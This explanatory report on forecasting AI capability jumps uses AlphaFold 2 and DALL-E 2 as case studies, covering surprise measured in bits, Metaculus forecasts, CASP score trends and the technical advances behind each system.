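# Anticipating notable AI systems: what DALL-E 2 and AlphaFold 2 teach about forecasting capability jumps

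## The two systems and how surprise is measured

AlphaFold 2 and DALL-E 2 are AI systems that arrived earlier, or worked better, than many people who followed the field had expected. AlphaFold 2, announced in November 2020, predicts the shapes of proteins. DALL-E 2, announced in April 2022, creates pictures from written descriptions. They are useful cases for learning to anticipate comparable advances because we can check surviving forecasts from before each announcement against what happened. This requires a few forecasting terms and, most importantly, a definition of surprise that doesn't depend on how people felt afterwards.

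### What the two systems do

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and much of what it does in a living cell depends on that shape. Laboratories can measure the shape, but this can take years for a single protein. AlphaFold 2 takes the amino acid sequence, compares it with related sequences from databases, and predicts the protein's shape. It also estimates which parts of the prediction are reliable. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, made the system.

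DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2 on 30 November 2020, with the results of CASP14. CASP is a contest, held every two years, in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have only just determined and have not yet published. Its main measure, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts close to their true positions. The contest's co-founder John Moult informally treats about 90 as competitive with a laboratory result. According to DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), the system's median score was 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 over the hardest category. Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* reports that the system beat around 100 other teams. The peer-reviewed account, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), appeared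 the following July.

DALL-E 2 generates pictures from written descriptions and lets users edit images. OpenAI introduced the first DALL-E in January 2021 and announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022. PetaPixel's report from the same day, *OpenAI’s New Tech Lets You Generate Any ‘Photo’ By Just Describing It* (2022), includes the sample prompt "an astronaut playing basketball with cats in space". A picture has no laboratory measurement to compare it with, so OpenAI asked people which version they preferred. Evaluators favoured DALL-E 2 over the first version 88.8% of the time for photorealism and 71.7% of the time for matching the caption, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page.

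### Probabilities, questions and scores

In this report, a forecast is a probability for an answer to a definite question. Metaculus, an online platform whose users have been forecasting AI progress since 2016, mostly takes questions of the form "will X happen by date Y?", "when will X happen?" or "what will the value of X be?" According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, readers of a good question could agree, before and after the event, on whether the outcome fits the question's terms. Those terms are called the resolution criteria, and a question "resolves" when someone applies them. The platform combines its users' answers into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

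A forecaster with little other information can start from a base rate, which is how often that kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. If it happened within the forecast period in 3 of 30 such cases, the starting estimate is 10%.

A single outcome can't prove a forecast wrong unless the forecast was 0% or 100%, but a long run of forecasts can show that a forecaster's probabilities are off. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so of 100 events given a 70% chance, about 70 should occur. Good calibration alone is not very useful, since a forecaster who answers every question with the base rate may be well calibrated and still have no idea which events will happen. Scoring rules reward both calibration and giving high probabilities to the outcomes that occur.

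The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An 80% forecast on an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and lower is better. For many questions, the score is the mean across them, as in University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The same 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22, and closer to zero is better. A forecast that gave the actual outcome 0% scores minus infinity under the definition in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*.

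Surprise, as a quantity, is the logarithmic score with the sign flipped and the base changed to 2. If a forecaster gave probability p to what happened, the surprise is log2(1/p), in bits. One bit is the surprise of calling a coin flip wrongly. (An Alignment Forum post on the subject, *Scoring Rules*, notes that "surprisal" is another name for the log score.)

| Probability given to the event | Surprise if it happens | Brier score if it happens |
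| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.0 bit | 0.25 |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.81 |
| 2% | 5.6 bits | 0.96 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 bits | 0.998 |

An event with a 2% probability is less likely than five heads in a row but more likely than six. The last two rows show why bits suit rare events better than Brier scores do. A forecast of 0.1% is twenty times lower than one of 2%. If the event happens, the two forecasts get nearly the same Brier score, but the surprise is more than four bits higher for the 0.1% forecast.

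Under either score, forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. If someone believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected surprise of 0.88 bits. Reporting 90% to look bold raises it to 1.10 bits, and hedging at 50% raises it to 1.00.

Protein structure prediction provides a real example, though it doesn't quite fit the idea that AI always surprises people by coming early. In December 2021, the question *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) opened on Metaculus, referring to the next CASP. The community prediction stood at 90%, and the question resolved No. The community had given that outcome 10%, so its surprise was 3.3 bits. One forecaster, in an essay on Metaculus, had given an Alphabet win 40%. He expected an Alphabet entry to do well but saw only an even chance that the company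 would enter at all. His surprise was log2(1/0.6), or 0.7 bits. One question can't establish that he was the better forecaster, but it shows that doubt about a company's plans can matter more to a forecast than a correct view of its technology.

### How much surprise is too much

A calibrated forecaster should sometimes be surprised. About one in twenty of the events given a 5% chance should happen, and each one that does carries 4.3 bits of surprise. Over twenty independent events of this kind, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Over a hundred, the chance that none happens is about 0.6%, so seeing none would suggest that the forecaster's 5% should have been lower.

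Surprise should therefore be compared with its expected level. A calibrated forecaster who gives each event a 5% chance averages 0.29 bits of surprise per question, most of it from the rare hits, when the event happens. An average of 1 bit over a large set of such questions would be strong evidence of bad probabilities. A single hit is weak evidence, and on this view AlphaFold 2 and DALL-E 2 are two hits that people picked out because they were striking.

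### Timing, size and kind

The formula needs a p, and how one finds it depends on what went wrong with the forecast.

Surprise in timing means that people expected the event, but later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. The median forecast for a system that writes simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine, from a specification and examples was 8.2 years, or about 2024. By April 2022 OpenAI's Codex could write working code some of the time, though it is debatable whether it met the survey's exact wording. An early arrival need not be a big surprise. The median is the date by which the forecast gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, so an arrival just before it carries about one bit of surprise. Measuring the surprise more precisely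 requires the probabilities the forecast gave to earlier dates as well as the median.

The tail also depends on how the survey question is worded. Grace and colleagues worded some questions as "by what year is there a 50% chance?" and others as "what is the chance within 10 years?" In their regression, the first wording brought the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task about 29% closer, though the effect was only just statistically significant. Still, question wording can affect the number of bits of surprise calculated from a survey.

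A result is a surprise in size when people expected progress, but less of it. Suppose that before CASP14, a biologist gave a 10% chance to a winning median score of 85 or higher. The result of 92.4 then surprised her by at least 3.3 bits, since she can't have given more than a 10% chance to a score that high.

A capability is a surprise in kind when nobody had asked forecasters about it. The 32 milestones in the 2016 survey include folding laundry, winning at Angry Birds and composing a Top 40 song, but not predicting protein structures or drawing a picture from a sentence. The respondents weren't generally pessimistic, since they expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, but without a p for either system, we can't compute surprise. What a list omits depends on who wrote it. The CASP organisers had been testing structure prediction since 1994, so AlphaFold 2 could surprise their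 community only in timing and size, but it was a surprise in kind to a reader of the survey.

### Why the forecast has to come first

Once people know an outcome, they tend to judge it more foreseeable than it looked beforehand and to misremember their earlier opinions to fit. This hindsight bias makes recollection nearly useless for measuring p, but a dated forecast stays the same after its author learns the outcome.

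Testimony can also err in the other direction. In DeepMind's announcement, Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate and then president of the Royal Society, called the result a "stunning advance" that had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". He was well placed to know, but he was speaking after the event, in the developer's publicity, about predictions he doesn't cite. His remark is good evidence that the result astonished people, but poor evidence of how likely anyone had thought it was beforehand. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI, takes a sensible approach to a similar question about language models. It puts forecasting contests and earlier surveys first, and labels what researchers said afterwards "anecdata".

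### The Metaculus tally

The most direct attempt to use dated forecasts on these two systems is *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, by the Metaculus user AABoyles. He entered it in Metaculus' *AI Progress Essay Contest*, which closed on 16 April 2022. The essay links to the DALL-E 2 announcement, so he presumably finished it within ten days of that system's appearance. He started from a tweet by Miles Brundage of OpenAI listing problems that used to be very hard for AI, and looked up what the Metaculus community had predicted for each. He counted a milestone as a surprise if its predicted date had moved closer to the present.

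| Field | Surprised? | What lay behind the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protein folding | No | Metaculus asked too late to be surprised |
| Image generation | "Kinda" | The date on a loosely related question was moving closer |
| StarCraft | Yes | DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional while the community expected six more months |
| Poker with three or more players | No | The community was near 50%, and the question expired two years before the breakthrough |
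| Winograd schemas (working out what a pronoun refers to) | No | The organisers cancelled the competitions |
| Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game | Unknown, probably not | The predicted date had passed without success |
| Physical tasks | Unknown | No robot had yet assembled Lego sets or won at football as the questions required |
| School tests | Unknown | Questions still open |
| Programming | Yes | The community expected it soon, and it came sooner |

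The verdict on image generation is the least reliable. AABoyles found no question about systems that generate images from text, and settled for one about whether the Japanese comics magazine *Shonen Jump* would use such a system and credit it as an author. The answer depends on an editor's decision at least as much as on progress in image generation. The question also opened only after OpenAI had published the first DALL-E, so it can't show whether forecasters expected that system.

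AABoyles calls his measure "extremely simplistic", says that many of the questions fit the milestones badly, and admits that he set no threshold for surprise in advance. He also warns against counting up the yes answers, and points out that a well-calibrated forecaster will be surprised by slowness about as often as by speed. He does claim that the community was sometimes caught off guard, and so could be caught off guard by more general AI too. That holds as a claim about what is possible. He also suggests that readers should expect transformative AI sooner, but to support this, fast surprises would have to be more common than the stated probabilities implied, and a tally without probabilities can't show that.

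A moving forecast date is still a decent signal. When an event could happen at any time and hasn't yet, a sensible forecast tends to drift later as the months go by, so a date that moves earlier usually means that news has come in. But the size of the move doesn't show how much surprise there was. AABoyles noticed, for instance, that full mastery of StarCraft seemed to stay seven months away forever. A forecaster who sees the same chance of success every month would report that. If seven months is the median, though, each seven months without success had a 50% chance of happening and adds one bit of surprise. After 28 months, the community would have accumulated four bits of surprise at how slow progress was.

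Metaculus also has a question about surprise, *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?*, where AGI is artificial general intelligence. The community prediction, from 526 forecasters, was 80%. A forecaster can coherently expect a sharp jump in the predicted date of AGI, but can't coherently expect that jump to make the date earlier on average while leaving today's prediction unchanged.

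### No surprise on the platform, astonishment in the field

The "No" for protein folding seems inconsistent with Ramakrishnan's "decades". The mismatch is greater in the organisers' summary, Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest*, which states that progress in protein folding "was anticipated". AABoyles had written that the question came too late to register a surprise, which is different from having predicted the result.

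Part of the gap comes from the choice of baseline date. DeepMind's first AlphaFold had won CASP in 2018, and anyone who adjusted to that news would have been less surprised in 2020. A forecaster might, for example, have given the 2020 result a 2% chance before the 2018 contest and 40% after it. AlphaFold 2 would then carry 5.6 bits of surprise measured against the earlier forecast and 1.3 bits against the later one. The 4.3-bit difference comes from the forecaster's update on the 2018 news. A specialist looking back over a career uses a much earlier baseline than a forecasting platform does, and this affects the comparison regardless of what protein scientists themselves expected.

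Measured surprise also depends on how the question is worded. The Metaculus question that AABoyles used was whether a breakthrough would come before 2031. Suppose someone gave that a 90% chance, but gave only a 5% chance to a breakthrough before 2021. If the breakthrough came in November 2020, the surprise would be 0.15 bits on the question as written. The 4.3 bits of surprise about timing would go unrecorded because nobody wrote a question with the earlier deadline. A yes-or-no threshold also leaves out surprise about the size of the breakthrough, since scores of 90 and 99 resolve the question the same way.

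It can also be unclear whether the forecast event happened. AABoyles gives AlphaFold 2's final score as 87, just short of the question's threshold of 90, but that is the median for only the hardest targets. The median for all targets was 92.4. More than two years after the announcement, Metaculus still showed the question as unresolved, with a forecast of 99%.

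## Why AlphaFold 2 came earlier than its own field expected

The Metaculus question about a protein breakthrough before 2031 doesn't supply a forecast made before AlphaFold 2. Metaculus' listing shows no opening date or earlier history. A Metaculus user's 2021 essay mentions the question as an existing one, but it also gives no value from before 30 November 2020. Protein scientists left better evidence. In December 2018 the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, a CASP contestant, extended the trend in the contest's scores and wrote down where it led.

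### The contest and its scale

CASP suits forecasters because contestants can't tune their methods to structures that nobody has published. For the 2020 round, the organisers posted amino acid sequences from May through August and collected predictions until mid-September, according to CASP's *14th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction*. Research groups usually had three weeks for each protein, and automatic servers had 72 hours. Independent assessors then compared the entries with the laboratory structures. The organisers' overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), reports that 97 groups tested 215 methods that year. The assessors split large proteins into domains, which are parts that fold more or less as units, and sort them by difficulty.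 The hardest category, free modelling, contains domains with no detectable relative of known structure, so contestants have no template to copy.

To calculate GDT_TS, the assessors lay the predicted chain over the measured one and find the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom is within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of its measured position. They then average the four percentages. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom.) A prediction that puts every amino acid within 4 ångströms, half of them within 2 and a tenth within 1 scores (10 + 50 + 100 + 100)/4 = 65. One that puts every amino acid within 2 ångströms and 70% within 1 scores 92.5. Most of the last 25 points or so therefore come from shifting atoms by an ångström or two in a structure whose general shape is already right.

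AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) gives rules of thumb for the scale. A random prediction scores about 20. At about 50 the chain follows roughly the right path through space, and at about 70 it follows that path accurately. Above 90 the small details are also right, including the side chains that stick out from the backbone. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), the organisers' overview of the 2018 round, gives slightly different thresholds, with a random model scoring 20 to 30 and many atomic details correct from about 75. Nobody expects 100, because laboratory structures also contain errors.

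### Progress up to 2018

For about ten years before the 2012 contest, the best scores in free modelling hardly moved. Crow reports in *Go with the fold*, a Chemistry World feature, that the community was on the brink of abandoning the contest until 2014. The contest was revived by a method of inferring a protein's structure from its evolution. Suppose a negatively charged amino acid sits next to a positively charged one in the folded protein. If a mutation flips the charge of the first, the protein may no longer hold together unless the second flips too. Over millions of years the two positions change together, and a program that compares thousands of related sequences can detect this and infer that they touch.

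For many years, programs that predicted such contacts were right only about 20% of the time. The best precision reached 47% in 2016, after researchers found better statistical methods for separating direct contacts from indirect ones. It reached 70% in 2018, when several groups used deep neural networks. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the rise in structure scores largely to these contact predictions and to the distance predictions that grew out of them. In earlier rounds the best scores dropped steeply as the proteins got harder, but in 2018 they stayed above 60 even for the hardest.

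DeepMind's first AlphaFold debuted in that round and won free modelling. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), AlQuraishi compared its gain in mean GDT_TS with the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016. AlphaFold 1 gained about 1.8 times as much, or "two CASPs in one". The runner-up, from Yang Zhang's group, gained almost exactly as much as the trend implied.

That comparison uses a baseline averaged from only two steps, and AlQuraishi warned readers to treat it with great caution. He describes the step from 2012 to 2014 as barely visible and the step from 2014 to 2016 as about as large as AlphaFold 1's. AlphaFold 1 therefore broke the trend only when compared with the two-step average, not with the most recent step. He also noticed that the 2016 advance got few headlines because no famous company was behind it, so someone who followed the news rather than the scores would have dated the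 acceleration two years late.

### AlQuraishi's forecast

AlQuraishi wrote that if the trend including AlphaFold 1 continued, the mean GDT_TS might reach about 85 in two more contests, or four years. He would then consider the problem solved for the overall path of the chain. But he saw "no real reason to believe" that the trend would continue without new conceptual breakthroughs, and laboratories weren't producing new structures at an increasing rate, so waiting for more data wouldn't help. On a stricter version of the score, which rewards fine detail, the best entries were much further from a solution. He also suspected that people had left the conference too optimistic, since DeepMind's arrival in the field was a one-time event. The peer-reviewed version, *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019), changed the estimate for reaching 85 to about five years.

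He also had a forecast for the fine detail, which he didn't publish at the time. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he recalled expecting it to take another ten years for most targets to score above 90, which put the event in the late 2020s. This recollection is more credible than most, because hindsight bias would have pulled the date he remembered towards 2020. He also told people on Twitter who credited him with predicting the result that he "most certainly had not". His astonishment may have led him to exaggerate the ten years a little.

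### The 2020 result

AlphaFold 2's median score over all targets was 92.4. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind's account of the contest, reports that AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on 58 of 92 domains. Its summed z-score was 244.0, against 90.8 for the next group. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which an entry beats the average entry for the same target, so the sum measures AlphaFold 2's lead over its rivals rather than its accuracy.

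AlQuraishi counted AlphaFold 2's model as the best for 88 of 97 targets, whereas AlphaFold 1 had been best for about a third. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only four targets on which another group scored higher. The two counts probably differ because AlQuraishi's total includes about four targets for which DeepMind didn't submit a model, since he mentions 93 predictions. The assessors found the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few rounds, so easy proteins don't explain the lead.

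Some accounts instead give 87, which is the free-modelling median. The same number also appears elsewhere in the results, since the mean over all five models that DeepMind could submit for each domain was 87.3, and 87 domains scored above 70.

The published forecast should be compared with the free-modelling scores, because AlQuraishi had drawn his trend for that category. AlphaFold 1's median there was about 59 in 2018. A straight line from that score to the 85 forecast for 2022 passes through 72 in 2020, when AlphaFold 2 scored 87. The gain over those two years was 28 points, a little over twice the 13 expected, even though AlphaFold 1 had already made the trend steeper. This comparison is only approximate because it mixes means and medians. By this measure, AlphaFold 2 reached the accuracy that AlQuraishi had tentatively forecast for 2022 one contest early, in 2020.

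The unwritten forecast was off by about eight years, and this is the miss that fits the word "astonishing". How many bits of surprise it carried depends on how sure AlQuraishi was, which he never stated. Two people who in December 2018 put the median date ten years away would both have told an interviewer "about ten years", but the result could have surprised them by different amounts. If one thought success had the same chance each year until it happened, she gave about 13% to success within two years, and the result surprised her by 3 bits. If the other's uncertainty was a bell curve around 2028 with a standard deviation of three years, she gave it about 0.4%, and the surprise was 8 bits.

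The rest of the field progressed much as AlQuraishi had expected. In 2018 he thought the median error would fall to 4 ångströms by 2022, and he judged the runner-up in 2020 to be roughly in line with that. By then other groups had also passed AlphaFold 1's level, some of them with automatic servers that anyone could use. But AlphaFold 2's median error was 1.6 ångströms, so his forecast was decent for every entrant except the one whose result determined when the problem was solved.

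### What DeepMind changed

Jumper and colleagues call the 2020 system "entirely different" from the 2018 one, though both begin by searching databases for related sequences and aligning them position by position.

AlphaFold 1 then worked in separate stages. A program reduced the alignment to summary statistics, chiefly how strongly each pair of positions had changed together. A neural network used these statistics to predict how likely the distance between each pair of amino acids was to fall within each of a set of ranges. DeepMind converted the probabilities into an energy function that gave likely distances low energy, and an ordinary optimisation routine bent the chain until the energy stopped falling. The network's training covered only the steps up to the distance predictions, so errors in the final shape couldn't be used to correct it.

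DeepMind's first change was to keep the alignment itself. AlphaFold 2 applies attention to it, a technique in which a network calculates how much weight to give each part of its input when interpreting the other parts. The network processes the aligned sequences alongside a grid of information about pairs of positions, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. A first guess that two regions are close can change how much weight a group of sequences gets, and the new weights then refine the guess. AlQuraishi saw several advantages in this, including that the network can give less weight to sequences unrelated to the target and can detect patterns involving three or more positions. Statistics about pairs may miss such patterns, and a program that has discarded the sequences can't recover those patterns at a later stage.

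AlphaFold 2 also needs far fewer sequences than the methods that consider pairs of positions, which had needed at least several hundred suitable ones and often used many more. Jumper and colleagues put the threshold for a good AlphaFold 2 prediction at around 30 sequences. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, they had 24 and still scored 87 with some manual intervention. A doctoral student who attended the conference reports in the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14* (2020) that the best-ranked models from two of the strongest academic groups got the core of the same protein wrong.

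The second change was end-to-end training. AlphaFold 2 produces atomic positions directly, and during training DeepMind compared these with the measured structure and used the error to adjust every stage of the network. Training on the final shape forces the network to produce distances that fit together, which predicting each pair separately does not. A network that predicts pairs separately might put atoms A and B 4 ångströms apart, B and C 4 apart, and A and C 12 apart, although no such triangle exists. AlphaFold 1 had to find the shape that came closest to matching such predictions.

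To build that shape, DeepMind designed a module whose output turns with the protein, so the network doesn't have to relearn the same structure for every orientation. DeepMind then ran the network repeatedly on its own output, which it calls recycling. The Oxford student recalled from graphs shown at the conference that the first pass often scored around 70 to 80, and that a few more passes raised the score above 90. AlQuraishi's trend line would have predicted about the first-pass score for the whole system.

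### Why the trend line left it out

AlQuraishi's 2018 comparison of the leading methods included no end-to-end system that used a full alignment. The successful systems used a full alignment but weren't end-to-end. Two experimental systems, his own RGN and John Ingraham and colleagues' NEMO, were end-to-end but used only the protein's own sequence or a profile of which amino acids occur at each position. The table adds AlphaFold 2 to his comparison.

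| System | Evolutionary input | Output of the network | End-to-end? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang group | Alignment, summarised | Contacts | No |
| Xu group | Alignment, summarised | Distances | No |
| AlphaFold 1 | Alignment, summarised | Probabilities of distances | No |
| NEMO | Sequence or profile | 3D structure | Yes |
| RGN | Profile | 3D structure | Yes |
| AlphaFold 2 | Raw alignment | 3D structure | Yes |

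Every point on the trend line came from a system that wasn't end-to-end. From 2014 onwards, the slope mostly measured how quickly researchers were getting better at extracting contacts and distances from summary statistics. Forecasters couldn't tell from those scores what would happen if a system didn't rely on such summaries. If anything, the old method's results suggested a slowdown. In 2018, the best groups' most confident contact predictions were already 100% correct for ten of the 31 free-modelling targets, so better contacts of this kind would add little for those proteins.

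The field also thought that getting from a correct outline to correct details would require simulating the forces between atoms. CASP had run a separate refinement contest since 2008 because its organisers believed that methods based on patterns in data would stop gaining accuracy before they got the details right. Kryshtafovych and colleagues now think this was wrong. But people who believed it had reason to expect a long wait, since refinement was improving slowly. In 2020 only four refinement methods improved their starting models on average. AlQuraishi says he might have called AlphaFold 2's accuracy unreachable without physics-based methods. His two dates, 2022 for the outline and the late 2020s for the details, fit the fast progress on the outline and the slow progress on the details. AlphaFold 2 didn't treat the details as a separate problem, so the slow trend in refinement didn't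 apply to it.

This doesn't make extrapolation useless. AlQuraishi had said that the trend line depended on conceptual breakthroughs. But he had no way to estimate the probability of one arriving within two years, which a line through four contests can't provide.

### Signs visible by mid-2020

In 2016 Jinbo Xu's group showed that deep learning could substantially improve contact prediction. AlQuraishi considers that paper the nearest thing the field had to the 2012 ImageNet result, which persuaded computer-vision researchers to take deep learning seriously. The paper was an excellent indication of where the field was heading. But by 2020 most of the leading groups had adopted the idea, and the 2018 scores already reflected its effect, so it gave no reason to expect progress faster than the trend. It also didn't indicate who would win. Xu published a method for predicting distances a few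 weeks before the 2018 results, and some contestants expected his group to come first.

AlphaFold 1's margin was the strongest of the public signs. A newcomer had made two contests' worth of progress in one, and the simplest forecast was that DeepMind might do so again. But a forecaster could also sensibly have read the margin as a one-off gain from fresh talent. AlQuraishi attributed about half of the gain to a few simple ideas and half to sophisticated engineering, and thought that academic groups could soon copy much of it. David Baker's laboratory did so between the two contests with a similar system, trRosetta.

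The end-to-end prototypes are harder to judge because they now seem to have anticipated AlphaFold 2. RGN and NEMO showed that a network could learn to go from sequence to structure without a separate folding program, but neither came close to the leading methods, and RGN did badly in the 2018 contest. A forecaster judging by results would have lowered their estimate of the approach. A more optimistic forecaster would have had to argue that the prototypes failed because they had too little evolutionary information, and that a full alignment would fix this. AlQuraishi was better placed than almost anyone to make that argument, but in 2019 he expected end-to-end methods to mature into a "complementary path". In 2020 he wrote that leaving out the alignments may have been a strategic mistake. The prototypes showed that a different kind of system was possible, which should have widened the range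 of plausible scores, but they did not indicate that it would reach 90.

DeepMind's continued work on proteins was also public knowledge. Early in 2020 it predicted structures for several proteins of the new coronavirus, and Jumper and colleagues mention that an earlier version of the CASP14 system took part in the community's exercise on that virus. The true structures were unknown, so at first nobody could tell how much better these predictions were than AlphaFold 1's. Even a team with money and a good record may not enter the next contest, which people forecasting an Alphabet win in 2022 had reason to consider. DeepMind had a group of full-time specialists working together on one problem, which AlQuraishi thinks mattered more than anything else except the particular people. That was good evidence for a strong entry, but DeepMind had been organised in the same way in 2018.

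Someone watching for enormous training runs would not have noticed AlphaFold 2's. DeepMind trained the system for a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors, which it described as relatively modest by the standards of large machine-learning models. Experts also disagreed about how soon the problem would be solved. While it was still open, Crow found some researchers who thought they could solve it "pretty soon". The Oxford student had chosen structure prediction for his doctorate because he assumed it would need several more years of work, and he believed most others assumed the same. Because "pretty soon" doesn't specify a date, neither group can count it as a successful forecast.

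Together, the signs justified a high probability that DeepMind would win if it entered, and a fair probability that it would beat the trend again. They were much weaker evidence for a median above 90. AlQuraishi knew all of these signs, and when he heard, before the public did, that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, he still guessed a median of only about 80. He learned the real figure a few days later.

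## Why DALL-E 2 caught observers off guard

Most of the improvement in realism that people admired in DALL-E 2 had been public for over three months when the system appeared in April 2022. OpenAI had described an earlier system, GLIDE, in December 2021, and when the company later compared the two, people found their pictures about equally realistic. Several people in the field say they hadn't expected such a jump in quality, while most people outside it seem not to have noticed the jump until DALL-E 2 appeared.

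### From DALL-E to Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced the first DALL-E on 5 January 2021, together with CLIP, a separate system that scores how well a picture matches a caption. DALL-E was a version of the language model GPT-3 with 12 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training. According to *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), the paper that followed in February, one network compresses each picture into a 32 × 32 grid of tokens. A larger network then treats the caption and the picture as a single sequence and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. To draw a picture, it reads a caption and continues the sequence for 1,024 tokens. Sharper pictures take much more computation, because doubling the grid's width and height quadruples the number of tokens. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, mentions that one image can take 30 seconds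 on a graphics processor.

On the day OpenAI announced DALL-E, the programmer Simon Willison called the examples "astonishing" on his blog (Willison, *5th January 2021*, 2021). But OpenAI showed DALL-E only through a controlled demonstration on its website. CLIP was easier to obtain, and during 2021 hobbyists used the public versions to steer other image generators. Katherine Crowson posted programs that combined CLIP with diffusion, the technique that GLIDE and DALL-E 2 would later use. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a related method that needed no new training. *CLIPDraw* (June 2021) describes a program that used CLIP to make simple drawings and sometimes matched a prompt by writing its words inside the picture.

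In May 2021, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI published a way to steer diffusion models towards a chosen category of picture. In December, they and six colleagues published GLIDE, which took a free-form caption instead of a category. DALL-E 2 followed in April 2022.

Google described its own system, Imagen, in May. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) reports that people preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's, both for quality and for how well they matched the caption. Google could hardly have built Imagen in under two months, so it must have been well into development before DALL-E 2 appeared. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as open source, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it.

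### How the parts fit together

CLIP consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for captions. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained the networks together on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, so that a picture's embedding is more similar to its own caption's than to those of unrelated captions. To measure similarity, a program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Suppose a photograph of a dog has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). A caption at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and is a good match, while one at (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.28. Real embeddings are much longer, and DALL-E 2's have 1,024 numbers.

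CLIP can score how well a picture matches a caption, but it can't generate pictures, so GLIDE and DALL-E 2 use diffusion. In training, researchers add random noise to real pictures, and the network learns to predict the noise. Its error is the average squared difference between the predicted and real noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until a picture remains. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) used 250 steps in their tests.

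Guidance strengthens the influence of the caption on this process. The hobbyists' method, CLIP guidance, nudges the picture at each step in the direction that raises its CLIP score. The more successful method is classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in 2021. The network predicts the noise twice, once with the caption and once with a blank, and the program exaggerates the difference:

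guided prediction = blank prediction + s × (caption prediction − blank prediction)

If the blank prediction for a pixel is 0.2, the caption prediction is 0.3, and s is 3, the guided prediction is 0.5. A larger s generally gives better pictures but less variety.

Classifier-free guidance is a small formula, but it greatly improved GLIDE's pictures. Nichol and colleagues rated the methods on the Elo scale, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings gives an expected win rate. Their ratings imply that people would prefer GLIDE's guided pictures to its unguided ones about 73% of the time for realism and 78% for matching the caption. CLIP guidance improved the caption match but barely affected realism. Aditya Ramesh, who invented DALL-E and co-invented DALL-E 2, told VentureBeat (2023) that nobody on the team had expected such a drastic improvement from classifier-free guidance.

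DALL-E 2 adds a stage before the diffusion. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes a network called the prior, which takes the caption and produces the CLIP embedding of a picture that would suit it. The decoder, a modified GLIDE, then draws a picture 64 pixels wide to fit that embedding, and two more diffusion networks enlarge it to 256 and then 1,024 pixels.

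The prior made the generated pictures much better, even though captions and pictures already share a space. When Ramesh and colleagues gave the decoder the caption's embedding instead, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) rose from 7.99 to 16.55. FID compares the statistics of a set of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower is better. The decoder had learned from embeddings of pictures, which aren't quite the same as embeddings of captions.

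The extra stage helps most with variety. In GLIDE, stronger guidance makes the pictures for a caption converge on similar colours and camera angles. In DALL-E 2 the prior has already settled the content, so stronger guidance improves the lighting and shadows without making the pictures more alike. The cost is that CLIP's embeddings are poor at recording which property belongs to which object. DALL-E 2 was worse than GLIDE at drawing a red cube on top of a blue cube, and it garbled written words. (Whether later systems would handle complicated prompts became the subject of a bet, which the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* claims to have won.)

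### How large the step from GLIDE was

Nichol and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures, one from GLIDE and one from the first DALL-E, and asked which looked more realistic or better matched a caption. People chose GLIDE's picture in 87% of the comparisons for realism and 69% of those for caption match, even though the researchers used CLIP to select DALL-E's best attempts and did not do so for GLIDE. GLIDE also had less than a third of DALL-E's parameters and took about the same amount of computing to train.

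Some of GLIDE's lead over DALL-E in realism came from its sharper images. When the researchers passed GLIDE's images through DALL-E's compression, which blurs them, GLIDE's win rate for realism fell to 66%.

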